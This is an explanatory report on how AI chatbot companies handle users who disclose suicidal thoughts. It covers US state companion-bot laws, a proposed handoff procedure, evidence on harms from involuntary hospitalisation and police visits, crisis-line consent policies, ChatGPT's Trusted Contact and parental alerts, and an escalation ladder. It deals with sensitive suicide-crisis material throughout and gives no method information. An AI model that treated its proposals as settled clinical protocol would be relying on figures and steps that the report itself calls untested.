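By 1 September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

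| State | In force | Duty to refer | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Notify the user of crisis services such as 988 | None in the section on referrals |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Notify the user of crisis services, including a hotline or text line | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Give contact details and a link for 988 or, for users under 25, optionally a youth line instead | Yearly public report by 31 December |
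| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Refer the user through an automated or human response | Yearly number of referrals, on the website and in the app |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Yearly to the attorney general |

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer the user. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

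California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, lets anyone injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Companies may not let a companion talk to users without a protocol, which they must publish. The bill defines a companion as a system "capable of meeting a user’s social needs" that can sustain a relationship over time. This definition may well include general assistants, but the bill exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

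The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a narrower definition, which includes asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so it could leave out some assistants that California's law covers. But it goes further after the first referral. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the companion must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. Tobey and colleagues found similar requirements in Colorado and Georgia for repeated or severe signs. The youth line option refers to services such as YouthLine, where trained teenagers answer. YouthLine's operator, Lines for Life, says in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that it campaigned for the law.

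The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) also requires companies to detect signs of eating disorders. Colorado's governor signed its act on 29 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Similar laws in Idaho and Nebraska take effect on 1 July 2027 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California added protections for children on 10 September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Any session limit needs to avoid cutting off a child in the middle of a crisis.

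California, Oregon and Washington all require companies to report how many referrals they make, but none requires them to find out whether anyone reached help. Showing one person the same banner five times could count as five referrals, while helping someone contact a counsellor counts as one. A rising count could mean more users in crisis, a better detector or more false alarms. Companies could make the figures more useful by also publishing how many people opened a crisis chat or pressed the call button, and how many later said that someone had answered.

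### A procedure for handing off

No trial has tested the following steps as a whole. They combine the Koko results with crisis-line practice and the faults described above.

1. **Judge the timing.** If the person may act soon, give the fastest route to help in the same reply as the question about their safety. Otherwise, let them explain what is wrong first. Contacting emergency services or someone they trust on their behalf raises questions of consent, so it needs separate rules.
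2. **Find out what they can use.** Ask which country they are in if it isn't clear, and whether they can talk aloud. Someone sharing a bedroom may only be able to text.
3. **Offer one or two routes.** "Would you text a crisis counsellor now? I'll stay here while you wait" is easier to answer than a list of eight organisations.
4. **Ask what might stop them.** Answer truthfully. If they are afraid of the police, explain what that service does and how often it sends anyone, but don't promise that it never will.
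5. **Make the first step small.** Open the text line or call screen for them, or draft the first message to a friend. Let them decide whether to send it.
6. **Check that someone answered.** "Has anyone replied yet?" is a better question than "Did you call?" If they are still waiting, keep them company. If they have given up, try another route.
7. **Step back once they are talking to someone.** Two conversations at once can be tiring. Tell them they can come back afterwards, and ask how it went when they do.

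The risk record should include both the referral and its result. For example, it could note that the user texted a crisis line on Tuesday, gave up after twenty minutes, and then spoke to her sister. If she has another bad night, the chatbot can begin by asking whether her sister is awake.

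## Count the harm done by escalating too far

A handoff depends on the person agreeing to it. In an intervention without consent, someone sends police or an ambulance anyway, and doctors may then hold the person in hospital against their will. People can lose their jobs and homes as a result, and perhaps their lives, and fear of forced help stops others from saying that they are suicidal. The usual defence of these interventions, that an unnecessary visit is embarrassing but a missed suicide is fatal, leaves out these harms.

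Researchers have hardly studied what happens when a chatbot company sends the police to a user, so the evidence comes from hospitals, crisis lines and schools. Some of it applies to chatbots much better than the rest.

### A natural experiment in Pittsburgh

Doctors tend to hospitalise the patients who worry them most, so a simple comparison with the patients they send home can't show the effect of hospitalisation. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When a relative, doctor or police officer there reports someone as a danger to themselves or others, an emergency physician examines the person and can hold them for up to five days. The next free physician takes the case, so which physician a patient sees within a given shift is close to random.

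That matters because physicians differ widely. Those near the lenient end of the range hospitalise 64% of the people they examine, and those near the strict end 93%. If patients who happen to see strict physicians do worse afterwards, hospitalisation is the likeliest reason. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of hospitalisation = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in hospitalisation rates

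Suppose deaths were 0.29 percentage points more common among the strict physicians' patients. Only 29 in every 100 patients (93 minus 64) would have gone to hospital under a strict physician but home under the other kind. Hospitalisation must therefore have raised the death rate among those 29 by one percentage point (0.29 ÷ 0.29).

The analysis covered 16,630 adults under 65, each examined for the first time between 2014 and 2023. Its results apply only to the roughly 43% of cases in which some physicians would hospitalise the person and others wouldn't. In these cases, hospitalisation raised the share who died by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

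Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. Earnings fell by about 19% in the following quarter, and more people went to a homeless shelter after at least a year without using one. Hospitalisation didn't lead more people to use outpatient care. Emanuel and colleagues considered whether drug users overdosed after losing their tolerance in hospital, but the extra deaths built up over several months instead of peaking at release.

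In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that patients reach physicians at random and that physicians affect patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. The data support the first assumption fairly well, since patients' recorded traits predicted who went to hospital but not which physician they saw. Nobody can test the second assumption directly. A physician who hospitalises readily might also talk to patients differently or arrange weaker follow-up for those who go home.

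Other limits matter more for chatbots. The main result combines suicides with overdoses, many of which may have been accidents. Only about half of the cases involved a reported suicide attempt, and nearly half involved a danger to others. The county's physicians hospitalised 78% of the people they examined, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere. The researchers agreed, in a reply to a reader of Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), that the effects almost certainly vary between programmes. Welle told MindSite News that abolishing the system would be a "tragic conclusion" to draw, and that the county should use it less (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, 2025).

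The decision most like a chatbot company's comes one step earlier, when a county official hears a report by telephone and decides whether police should bring the person in for an examination. Some officials approved 73% of reports and others 95%, so the researchers could study the effect of the examination itself. They found no significant effect on deaths or violent-crime charges, but the estimates were very imprecise and in the direction of harm.

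The Pittsburgh results therefore apply only loosely to chatbots, but they are still a reason for caution about low thresholds. When a company lowers its threshold for calling the police, it mostly adds borderline cases, the people for whom hospitalisation looked harmful.

### Where admission seems to help

Fallesen and Landersø, in *Psychiatric Hospital Admission and Later Mental Health, Crime, and Labor Market Outcomes*, reached a different result in Denmark. They also relied on chance timing, in this case how full the hospital had been in the weeks before a patient's first contact with it. Admission substantially reduced self-harm and crime in the short run, but led to more readmissions and weaker ties to work later. Their study covers psychiatric admission in general, while the Pittsburgh study covers only forced admission. That difference may matter, because in research cited by Emanuel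 and colleagues, patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards.

Ross and colleagues (2024) examined 196,610 visits by American veterans to emergency departments or urgent care for suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. About 12% attempted suicide in the following year, whether or not they were hospitalised, but there were large differences between patients. Among those who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalisation was associated with a drop in later attempts of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on diagnosis. It made no difference for most patients who had only suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that hospitalisation lowered the risk for 28% of patients and raised it for 24%.

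These estimates come from medical records, which leave out much of what a clinician sees. The veterans had a median age of 53, and nine in ten were men. The pattern is still useful to chatbot developers. Most users who disclose suicidal thoughts have probably not just made an attempt, so they resemble the veterans for whom hospitalization had no clear benefit. A user who says they tried to kill themselves last night resembles the veterans who seemed to benefit most from it, and may also have injuries that need treatment.

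### Suicide after leaving hospital

Suicide rates after psychiatric care are extremely high, and people sometimes cite them as proof that hospitals cause harm. Chung and colleagues (2017) pooled 100 studies of patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals. *Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings* (Wang, Swaraj and colleagues) covered suicidal patients who left an emergency department or general ward. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues) followed 72,275 people treated against their will in Swedish hospitals.

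| Patients | Time since discharge | Suicides per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| All psychiatric patients (Chung and colleagues) | First three months | 1,132 |
| All psychiatric patients (Chung and colleagues) | Whole follow-up | 484 |
| Psychiatric patients admitted for suicidal thoughts or behaviour (Chung and colleagues) | Whole follow-up | 2,078 |
| Suicidal patients leaving non-psychiatric care (Wang and colleagues) | First year | 851 |
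| Suicidal patients leaving non-psychiatric care (Wang and colleagues) | Whole follow-up | 483 |
| Involuntary patients in Sweden (Grossmann and colleagues) | First month | 2,941 |
| Involuntary patients in Sweden (Grossmann and colleagues) | First five years | 738 |

A person-year is one person followed for one year. A rate of 1,132 lasting three months therefore means about 283 deaths per 100,000 patients, or one in 350.

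These rates don't show that admission caused the deaths, because hospitals admit people who are already in danger. Suicidal patients who leave non-psychiatric care also die at a high rate. That rate is well below the 2,078 for patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals for the same reason, but doctors presumably admit the sickest patients. Karolinska Institutet's *High risk of suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (2025) also warns that the Swedish study doesn't show that involuntary treatment causes suicide.

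*Discharge from mental health service admissions as a short-term causal risk factor* (2026) removes part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. It examined 731 people who died by suicide within a year of leaving hospital. Their suicide rate was about 5.5 times as high in the two weeks after a discharge as at other times. Lasting differences between patients can't explain that, although a crisis that began shortly before the admission might. Even if leaving hospital does raise the risk, the reason could be that patients lose the protection the ward gave them.

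*Beyond risk*, an opinion article by Greiner, Huber and colleagues (2025), concludes that nobody has shown that hospital admission prevents suicide. It accepts that admission can still help in some situations, such as acute psychosis. It also cites a meta-analysis that linked a single session, usually spent making a safety plan and arranging follow-up, to about 30% fewer later suicide attempts. There may therefore be better evidence for this much less intrusive step than for admission.

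The discharge figures give a chatbot little reason to avoid calling for help, but they are a good reason to stay in touch afterwards. A user who comes back from hospital is in one of the most dangerous periods of their life, whoever arranged the admission, so the system shouldn't treat the crisis as over.

### When a crisis line sends the police

The best figures on unwanted visits from emergency services come from the 988 crisis line. Vibrant Emotional Health runs the network, and its *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) covers nearly 2 million calls from 2019 to 2023. According to CBS News, counsellors sent emergency services in about 2% of those calls, roughly half the time without the caller's consent. Among callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, a quarter got a visit they had agreed to and another quarter got one they hadn't. These figures imply that counsellors judged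 about 4% of callers to be at imminent risk.

Only a fraction of the network's more than 200 centres supplied data, and earlier studies cited in the white paper found quite different rates. Even so, most callers are very unlikely to see the police. Many people don't know that, or aren't reassured by it. Crime and Justice News' *Calling 988 In Mental Health Crisis Rarely Prompts 'Emergency Rescue'* cites a Pew survey in which about one in five American adults had a worry about calling 988 that involved law enforcement.

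A rate that is low for a crisis line could mean a very large number of police visits at a chatbot company. About 1.2 million OpenAI users show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If OpenAI sent police to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 visits a week, compared with about 20,000 visits without consent in all of the 988 data.

#### What callers say

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) collected accounts from people who had sought help from hotlines. Nearly 90% of participants hadn't wanted contact with emergency services, and 80% hadn't wanted to go to hospital, according to WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024). Trans Lifeline runs its own hotline and campaigns against sending help without consent, so the study probably attracted people with bad experiences.

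A smaller survey described by Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, has the same weakness. Twenty of its 43 respondents named the police when asked about the risks of calling a hotline. Respondents said that a visit could lead to job loss, expulsion from school, police violence or renewed contact with an abusive family. In other accounts on Mad in America, callers describe feeling misled and betrayed, and some report forced stripping and long detentions. These sources show that such harms can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

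The 988 Lifeline (2024) accepts much of the criticism, acknowledging that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous, especially for communities with a history of such harm. It recommends alternatives where possible, such as a safety plan or a mobile crisis team, but still holds that preventing a suicide can justify acting without the person's consent.

The danger is greater for some people than for others. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites December 2022 data in which 21% of the people who died in encounters with American police had a mental illness or a substance use disorder. Black residents make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population but 28% of the people examined there for involuntary hospitalisation. That gap could reflect differences in need, in who gets reported, or both. A chatbot company would usually know very little about the household it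 was sending officers to.

Some people are grateful that others stepped in. In Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle acknowledges that deBoer credits a hospital stay with saving his life. Welle adds that some people will always benefit, and that hospitalisation may be quite helpful in the clear-cut cases his study couldn't assess. Surveys of people with complaints won't reach many of those who benefited.

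Of all this evidence, the callers' accounts probably apply best to chatbots, because the same officers would come to the person's home if a chatbot called for help. That visit could easily be worse than one arranged by a crisis counsellor, who can stay on the line, explain what is happening and tell the responders what to expect.

### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Forced help also affects people who never receive it, because some hide their suicidal thoughts to avoid it. The meta-analysis *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, 2023) estimated that only about 46% of people with suicidal thoughts had told anyone.

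Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they admitted only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced. All 66 had concealed suicidal thoughts, so the figures don't apply to therapy clients in general. They hid these thoughts even though they had already found a therapist and were presumably paying for help.

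The same fear discouraged many Koko users from using crisis services, and it may be one reason some adolescents in the study by Bentley and colleagues lowered their ratings.

This evidence applies quite directly to chatbots, although nobody has tested that. If a company gives its chatbot the power to have people detained, some users will say less, and the company will lose warning signs from people it would never have reported. It couldn't easily measure the loss, because a drop in disclosures would look the same as an improvement in users' mental health.

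### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) shows what an alert might have gained and lost in her case. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist named Harry on her laptop.

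Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says Sophie hadn't revealed "the real depth of her agony" to her parents or her best friend, and that her therapist had no idea she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to connect with a trained person, which chatbots don't provide.

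Alerting someone could clearly have helped Sophie. She had two parents, a close friend and a therapist, and any of them might have acted on a message. None of them would have needed to send the police, and contacting her therapist would have been far less drastic than having strangers take her to hospital.

The possible loss depends on what Reiley's daughter would have done if she had known that ChatGPT could contact someone. She might have told it nothing, so that no one would have had a warning, or she might have turned to a person instead. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. If that is right, making it less attractive as a confidant could have helped.

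One case isn't enough to tell which is more common. News reports also tend to cover people who died after confiding in a chatbot, and rarely cover those who felt better afterward.

### False alarms about pupils' writing

Many American schools use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm and violence. This is the closest existing system to a chatbot that alerts other people, since a program reads ordinary text and adults then act on its output.

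RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023) found very little research on whether this software is accurate or prevents deaths. School staff, though, described alerts that led them to students in danger whom they would otherwise have missed.

*Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (Associated Press, 2025) reports figures from two school districts that use the surveillance program Gaggle. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of those hospitalisations were necessary.

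The false alarm rates are a fair guide to what a chatbot company should expect, because essays, jokes and song lyrics confuse both kinds of system. The Florida figure is a weaker guide, because schools know their pupils' names and where they are, can speak to them in person, and work under a state law that makes involuntary examination fairly easy to start. A chatbot can also ask the user what they meant before anyone else is alerted.

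### Deaths after a missed escalation

Escalating too rarely also does harm. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at the general rate of about 0.01% a year, that would be 90,000 deaths a year. Many of those people would never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and nobody knows how many of the others a visit would have saved. But if contacting someone prevented 1% of these deaths, it would save 900 people a year.

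A rough calculation shows when those lives would outweigh the deaths that forced help might cause. Suppose a company's alerts send police to 1,000 people, of whom 100 are about to attempt suicide, and doctors hospitalise 78% of the other 900, the overall share in Allegheny County. If hospitalisation raised those patients' risk of death by one percentage point, as it did in the borderline cases there, it would kill about seven of them. The visits would then have to save more than seven of the 100, which seems achievable.

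Now suppose that only ten of the 1,000 are about to make an attempt. Hospitalisation would cause nearly eight deaths among the rest, so the visits would have to save at least eight of the ten to offset them. Physicians would probably send more of these people home, which would mean fewer deaths, and the borderline effect may not apply to them. The calculation also leaves out lost jobs, trauma and the people who stop confiding. Still, it shows how much depends on the PPV, and 1% is realistic for a system trying to predict suicidal acts over the next few days.

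A company will probably pay more attention to the harm from missed warnings than to the harm from escalating too far, because a family can sue over a death, but the company can't easily count the users who stop confiding in its chatbot. Hospitals face similar pressure. According to *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, some institutions use risk assessments mainly to manage their own liability, and so admit patients who may not clearly benefit. A chatbot company could likewise start calling the police more often to protect itself, regardless of how this affects the user.

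## Decide when to contact others, and with whose consent

A company needs to write a rule in advance for when it will call the police if it doesn't want to make that decision out of fear of lawsuits. Crisis lines have such rules, but two of the best-known lines have different policies for when an adult is in danger and refuses help.

### Two crisis lines with different rules

988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors at every centre in the American network to ask everyone who makes contact whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. In chats and texts, the accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within the first five to seven messages.

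If someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor first tries to involve them in keeping themselves safe, which the policy calls "active engagement". The counsellor then looks for the least invasive step that would be enough, such as a safety plan, a friend who can come over or a visit from a mobile crisis team. The counsellor sends emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't do anything to stay safe or when an attempt is already under way. In those cases the counsellor has to act even if the person objects.

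The network defines imminent risk fairly narrowly. The counsellor must believe that, unless someone acts, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. Typically the person wants to die, intends to die, and is able to act on that intent. A wish to die doesn't meet the definition by itself.

A supervisor must be available to counsellors at all hours and should ideally approve each request for emergency services. A supervisor also reviews every request afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked. The centre must try to confirm that responders reached the person.

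Samaritans, which runs the best-known helpline in Britain and Ireland, starts from a different principle. Its *Our mission vision and values* lists "People making their own decisions" as a value, on the grounds that telling people what to do takes responsibility away from them. Samaritans may still tell others about any child, or about an adult who can't make decisions about their own safety, for example because they don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. It can act only if it has information that identifies the caller, and callers choose what to share.

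Samaritans' *Our principles* reports that in one recent year volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns about callers, and the charity made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the ambulance service or police. The charity handled about 2.9 million conversations in 2011. If it still handles a similar number, it makes such a referral in roughly one conversation in 2,400, whereas 988 counsellors send emergency services in about one call in 50. The comparison is rough because the two lines may attract different callers and some of Samaritans' referrals probably concern abuse rather than suicide.

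Both lines would send an ambulance to someone who had passed out after an attempt, if they knew where the person was. When a clear-headed adult says she will kill herself tonight and wants no help, the American counsellor must send someone if nothing else works, while the Samaritans volunteer would normally keep listening.

Some smaller British helplines have rules in between. CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy* allows staff to break confidentiality when someone is carrying out a suicide plan and has already given the details emergency services need. Self Injury Support never asks people who or where they are, but if someone at risk of serious harm or death has given both details, it calls 999 and always tells them it is calling.

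### What happens when a caller is at imminent risk

In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied how counsellors applied an earlier version of the American policy. In 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. They reported 491 such calls, including 99 in which an attempt was under way.

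| What happened | All 491 calls | Attempt under way (99 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller cooperated with at least one step | 76.4% | 57.6% |
| Emergency services went with the caller's cooperation | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services went without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk fell enough that no rescue was needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |

The categories overlap, because a caller might agree to one step and refuse another. In nearly all the calls where the risk fell enough, the caller had agreed to a milder step, such as a safety plan or a follow-up call. Counsellors therefore have a good chance of getting cooperation even from people they believe are about to act.

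The policy also corrected a tendency to do too little. In an earlier study by Mishara and colleagues, observers knew of emergency services going to only 6 of 33 callers who had an attempt under way. Drapeau (2024) traces the policy to that finding in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Vibrant's white paper on imminent risk. In another study from before the policy, counsellors began a rescue for 38% of callers who had just taken some action to kill themselves, compared with 77% in the 2012 calls.

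Callers who engaged with the counsellor were much more likely to cooperate. Counsellors intervened without consent in 54% of calls with low engagement and 18% of calls with high engagement. Volunteers did so more often than paid staff (43% against 24%), perhaps because they spent far fewer hours a week on the phones and had less practice. Someone at a chatbot company who reads a transcript can't engage the user, so they might also recommend intervention too readily.

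Gould and colleagues had to rely on the counsellors' own reports and couldn't follow up with the callers. So their study doesn't show how many people who got an unwanted visit would otherwise have died, or what happened to callers who didn't get one.

### Whether to override an adult's refusal

The main argument for overriding a refusal is that it may come from the crisis rather than from the person's settled wishes. Suicidal intent can fade within hours, and alcohol or extreme distress can temporarily distort someone's judgment. Counsellors believed that about a quarter of the callers in the 2012 study were intoxicated. Because death can't be undone, the person can only reconsider if they survive.

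This argument is strongest once an attempt is under way, because waiting may be fatal and the person may need treatment. It is weaker when someone has only said they intend to act. If the crisis is likely to pass within a few hours, keeping the person company until then might protect them as well as a police visit would. The argument also depends on the visit leading to something helpful, but in Pittsburgh, forced hospitalisation appeared to increase deaths among patients whose cases were borderline.

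Opponents reply that being suicidal doesn't in itself make an adult incapable of making their own decisions. They also point to the effect on trust. Samaritans offers confidentiality because people who feel safe are more likely to be open about their feelings. In a 2023 poll cited by Drapeau, 40% of American adults were concerned about being forced to go to hospital if they used 988. A rule that saves some of the people who disclose suicidal thoughts may also deter others from disclosing them, and some of those people may die as a result.

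Interventions can also be unfair, because a police visit is more dangerous for some people than for others, and what happens to a caller can depend on who answers. In a 2007 sample from four American centres, one sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. Trans Lifeline wants all interventions without consent to end. Vibrant revised its policy in December 2022, but a former crisis line director told Mad in America that in practice it was "not that different" from the old one. Never sending help could also be unfair, since people without friends or relatives nearby would have nobody to find them after an attempt.

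A chatbot company has weaker evidence than a crisis line about almost everything, including the user's tone of voice and address, and the person who decides whether to contact others may never have communicated with the user. These problems make it more likely that overriding a user's refusal will be a mistake, though they don't affect whether anyone may ever do so in principle.

For a company without its own crisis counsellors, a rule close to CALM's therefore seems easier to defend than the American 988 policy. The company would send help without consent when an attempt is under way or the person can no longer make decisions, but not because a clear-headed adult says they intend to act and refuses help. Some people will die who might have lived under the 988 policy. A company whose counsellors can join the chat has a better case for following that policy.

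### The decision rule and where it fails

The threshold formula used earlier for alerts can also help here. Let p be the probability that the person is in danger, H the harm of acting if they aren't, and B the net benefit of acting if they are. On average, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + B)

If B is nine times H, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

But nobody has measured B for a visit that a chatbot company requests. If B could be anywhere from half of H to 20 times H, the threshold could be anywhere from 67% to 5%, a range too wide to guide a decision. If the visit barely helps people who are in danger, B is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. If the visit makes things worse for them too, B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify the visit.

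The probability compared with the threshold must also be for the right event. The woman with the cat had a 21% chance of having active suicidal thoughts, which is above the 10% threshold, but the benefit of an emergency visit depends on whether she is about to make an attempt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100 people with active suicidal thoughts makes an attempt within a day. Her chance of doing so would be about 0.2%, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold. A 21% chance of active suicidal thoughts is enough reason to ask her a question, but not to send anyone to her home.

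The simple formula leaves out the loss of trust among other users, which occurs whether or not this person was in danger. If K is that cost for each intervention, the threshold becomes

p > (H + K) ÷ (H + B)

With B at nine times H, and K equal to H, the threshold doubles to 20%.

Finally, the formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the real alternative is usually a milder action. Suppose a police visit would bring a benefit of 9H, but a call to the person's brother would bring 8H and do almost no harm. The visit then adds only H, and its threshold rises from 10% to 50%. This is a good argument for taking the least invasive step, as the American policy requires. It also means a company should put more effort into finding someone like the brother than into refining its estimate of p.

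### How Trusted Contact works

People can settle part of the disagreement about consent for themselves, by deciding while they are well what should happen in a crisis. Some American patients do this with a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document that states how they want to be treated. ChatGPT has had a much simpler version for adults since 7 May 2026, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe as follows:

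1. The user opens the settings and nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature doesn't work until they do.
3. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
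4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, ChatGPT notifies the contact by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app.

The notification names the user and says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern. It asks the contact to check in, links to advice on how to do so, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It doesn't quote the chat. It tells the contact that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe and that they should call emergency services if they are worried about immediate danger. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

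The warning is the best part of the design because it lets users reach out in their own words before anyone else does. OpenAI promises that nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact unless the user has received the warning. But because the warning comes before the human review, some people will get it after writing a joke or a short story. Someone determined to die could also remove the contact after seeing the warning, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether that would stop a notification already under review.

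Keeping the chat private also creates a risk, because the contact can't tell whether the user had a passing thought of self-harm or has begun to prepare for it. A frightened friend with so little information may well call the police, leading to a visit the user didn't consent to, even though the feature is based on consent. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting users choose in advance how much the notification should reveal.

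Even a one-hour review is too slow for someone who may act within minutes, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI says the feature isn't an emergency service. It is more useful for someone whose risk has been building for days.

Many people who need the feature won't have set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setup may be difficult for someone in crisis. People who hide their thoughts from everyone, as Sophie Rottenberg did, are probably also the least likely to nominate a contact. ChatGPT could suggest the feature when a user who isn't in crisis mentions having been suicidal in the past, so that they have time to choose a contact and talk to that person about it.

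### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts for teenagers earlier, with the parental controls it launched on 29 September 2025. Parents can link their account to their child's by email invitation if the child is 13 or older, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out.

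OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false and would rather alert a parent unnecessarily than miss an emergency, according to the trade publication HLTH (2025). Under the decision rule, this is reasonable if a false alarm usually leads to no more than an awkward conversation. It is a bad choice for a teenager whose parents are violent, or one who has told ChatGPT that they are gay and fears being thrown out of their home if their parents learn this.

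Teenagers can also turn the controls off, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so. The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest the alerts may not work reliably even when the controls are on.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that when the controls launched, the company was still working out when and how to contact the police or other emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. It also says that OpenAI would share only the information needed to protect the teenager.

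Character.AI, whose companions are popular with teenagers, introduced similar parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), but parental controls don't necessarily include crisis alerts. Ash's safeguards, as Slingshot AI's researchers describe them, leave it to the user to seek help.

### A ladder of responses

The steps below are a proposal for adult users, based on the crisis-line policies and on Trusted Contact. The chatbot can start at any step. For example, someone who writes that they have just tried to kill themselves needs an ambulance, so the chatbot shouldn't work through the earlier steps first.

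| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides | What the user hears | When to step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | No sign of danger | Chatbot | Nothing about safety | Not applicable |
| Direct question | A hint, or a change from the person's usual state | Chatbot | What prompted the question | They say no, and nothing else is worrying |
| Continued attention to safety | Suicidal thoughts without intent | Chatbot, with stricter checks on its replies | That it may return to the subject | The thoughts have eased, and they can explain what changed |
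| Handoff with the user's agreement | Intent, preparations, or thoughts they can't cope with alone | User | What the service does, and whether it may send anyone | They have reached someone and feel able to stay safe |
| Human review | Intent to act soon, with no successful handoff | Trained reviewer | That a person may read the conversation | The reviewer finds no serious danger |
| Message to a contact chosen in advance | A reviewer confirms serious danger | Reviewer, under the user's earlier consent | Who will get the message, and what it reveals | The two have spoken, and the immediate danger has passed |
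| Emergency services with consent | A threat to life that milder help can't remove | User and reviewer | Who is coming, and what they know | Responders confirm that they have reached the person |
| Emergency services without consent | An attempt under way, or someone in immediate danger who can't make decisions | Senior clinician | The same, unless telling them would increase the danger | Responders confirm, and follow-up begins |

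A risk score can move a conversation up the reviewers' queue, but each later step depends on something the person has said or done, so the evidence column doesn't list risk scores.

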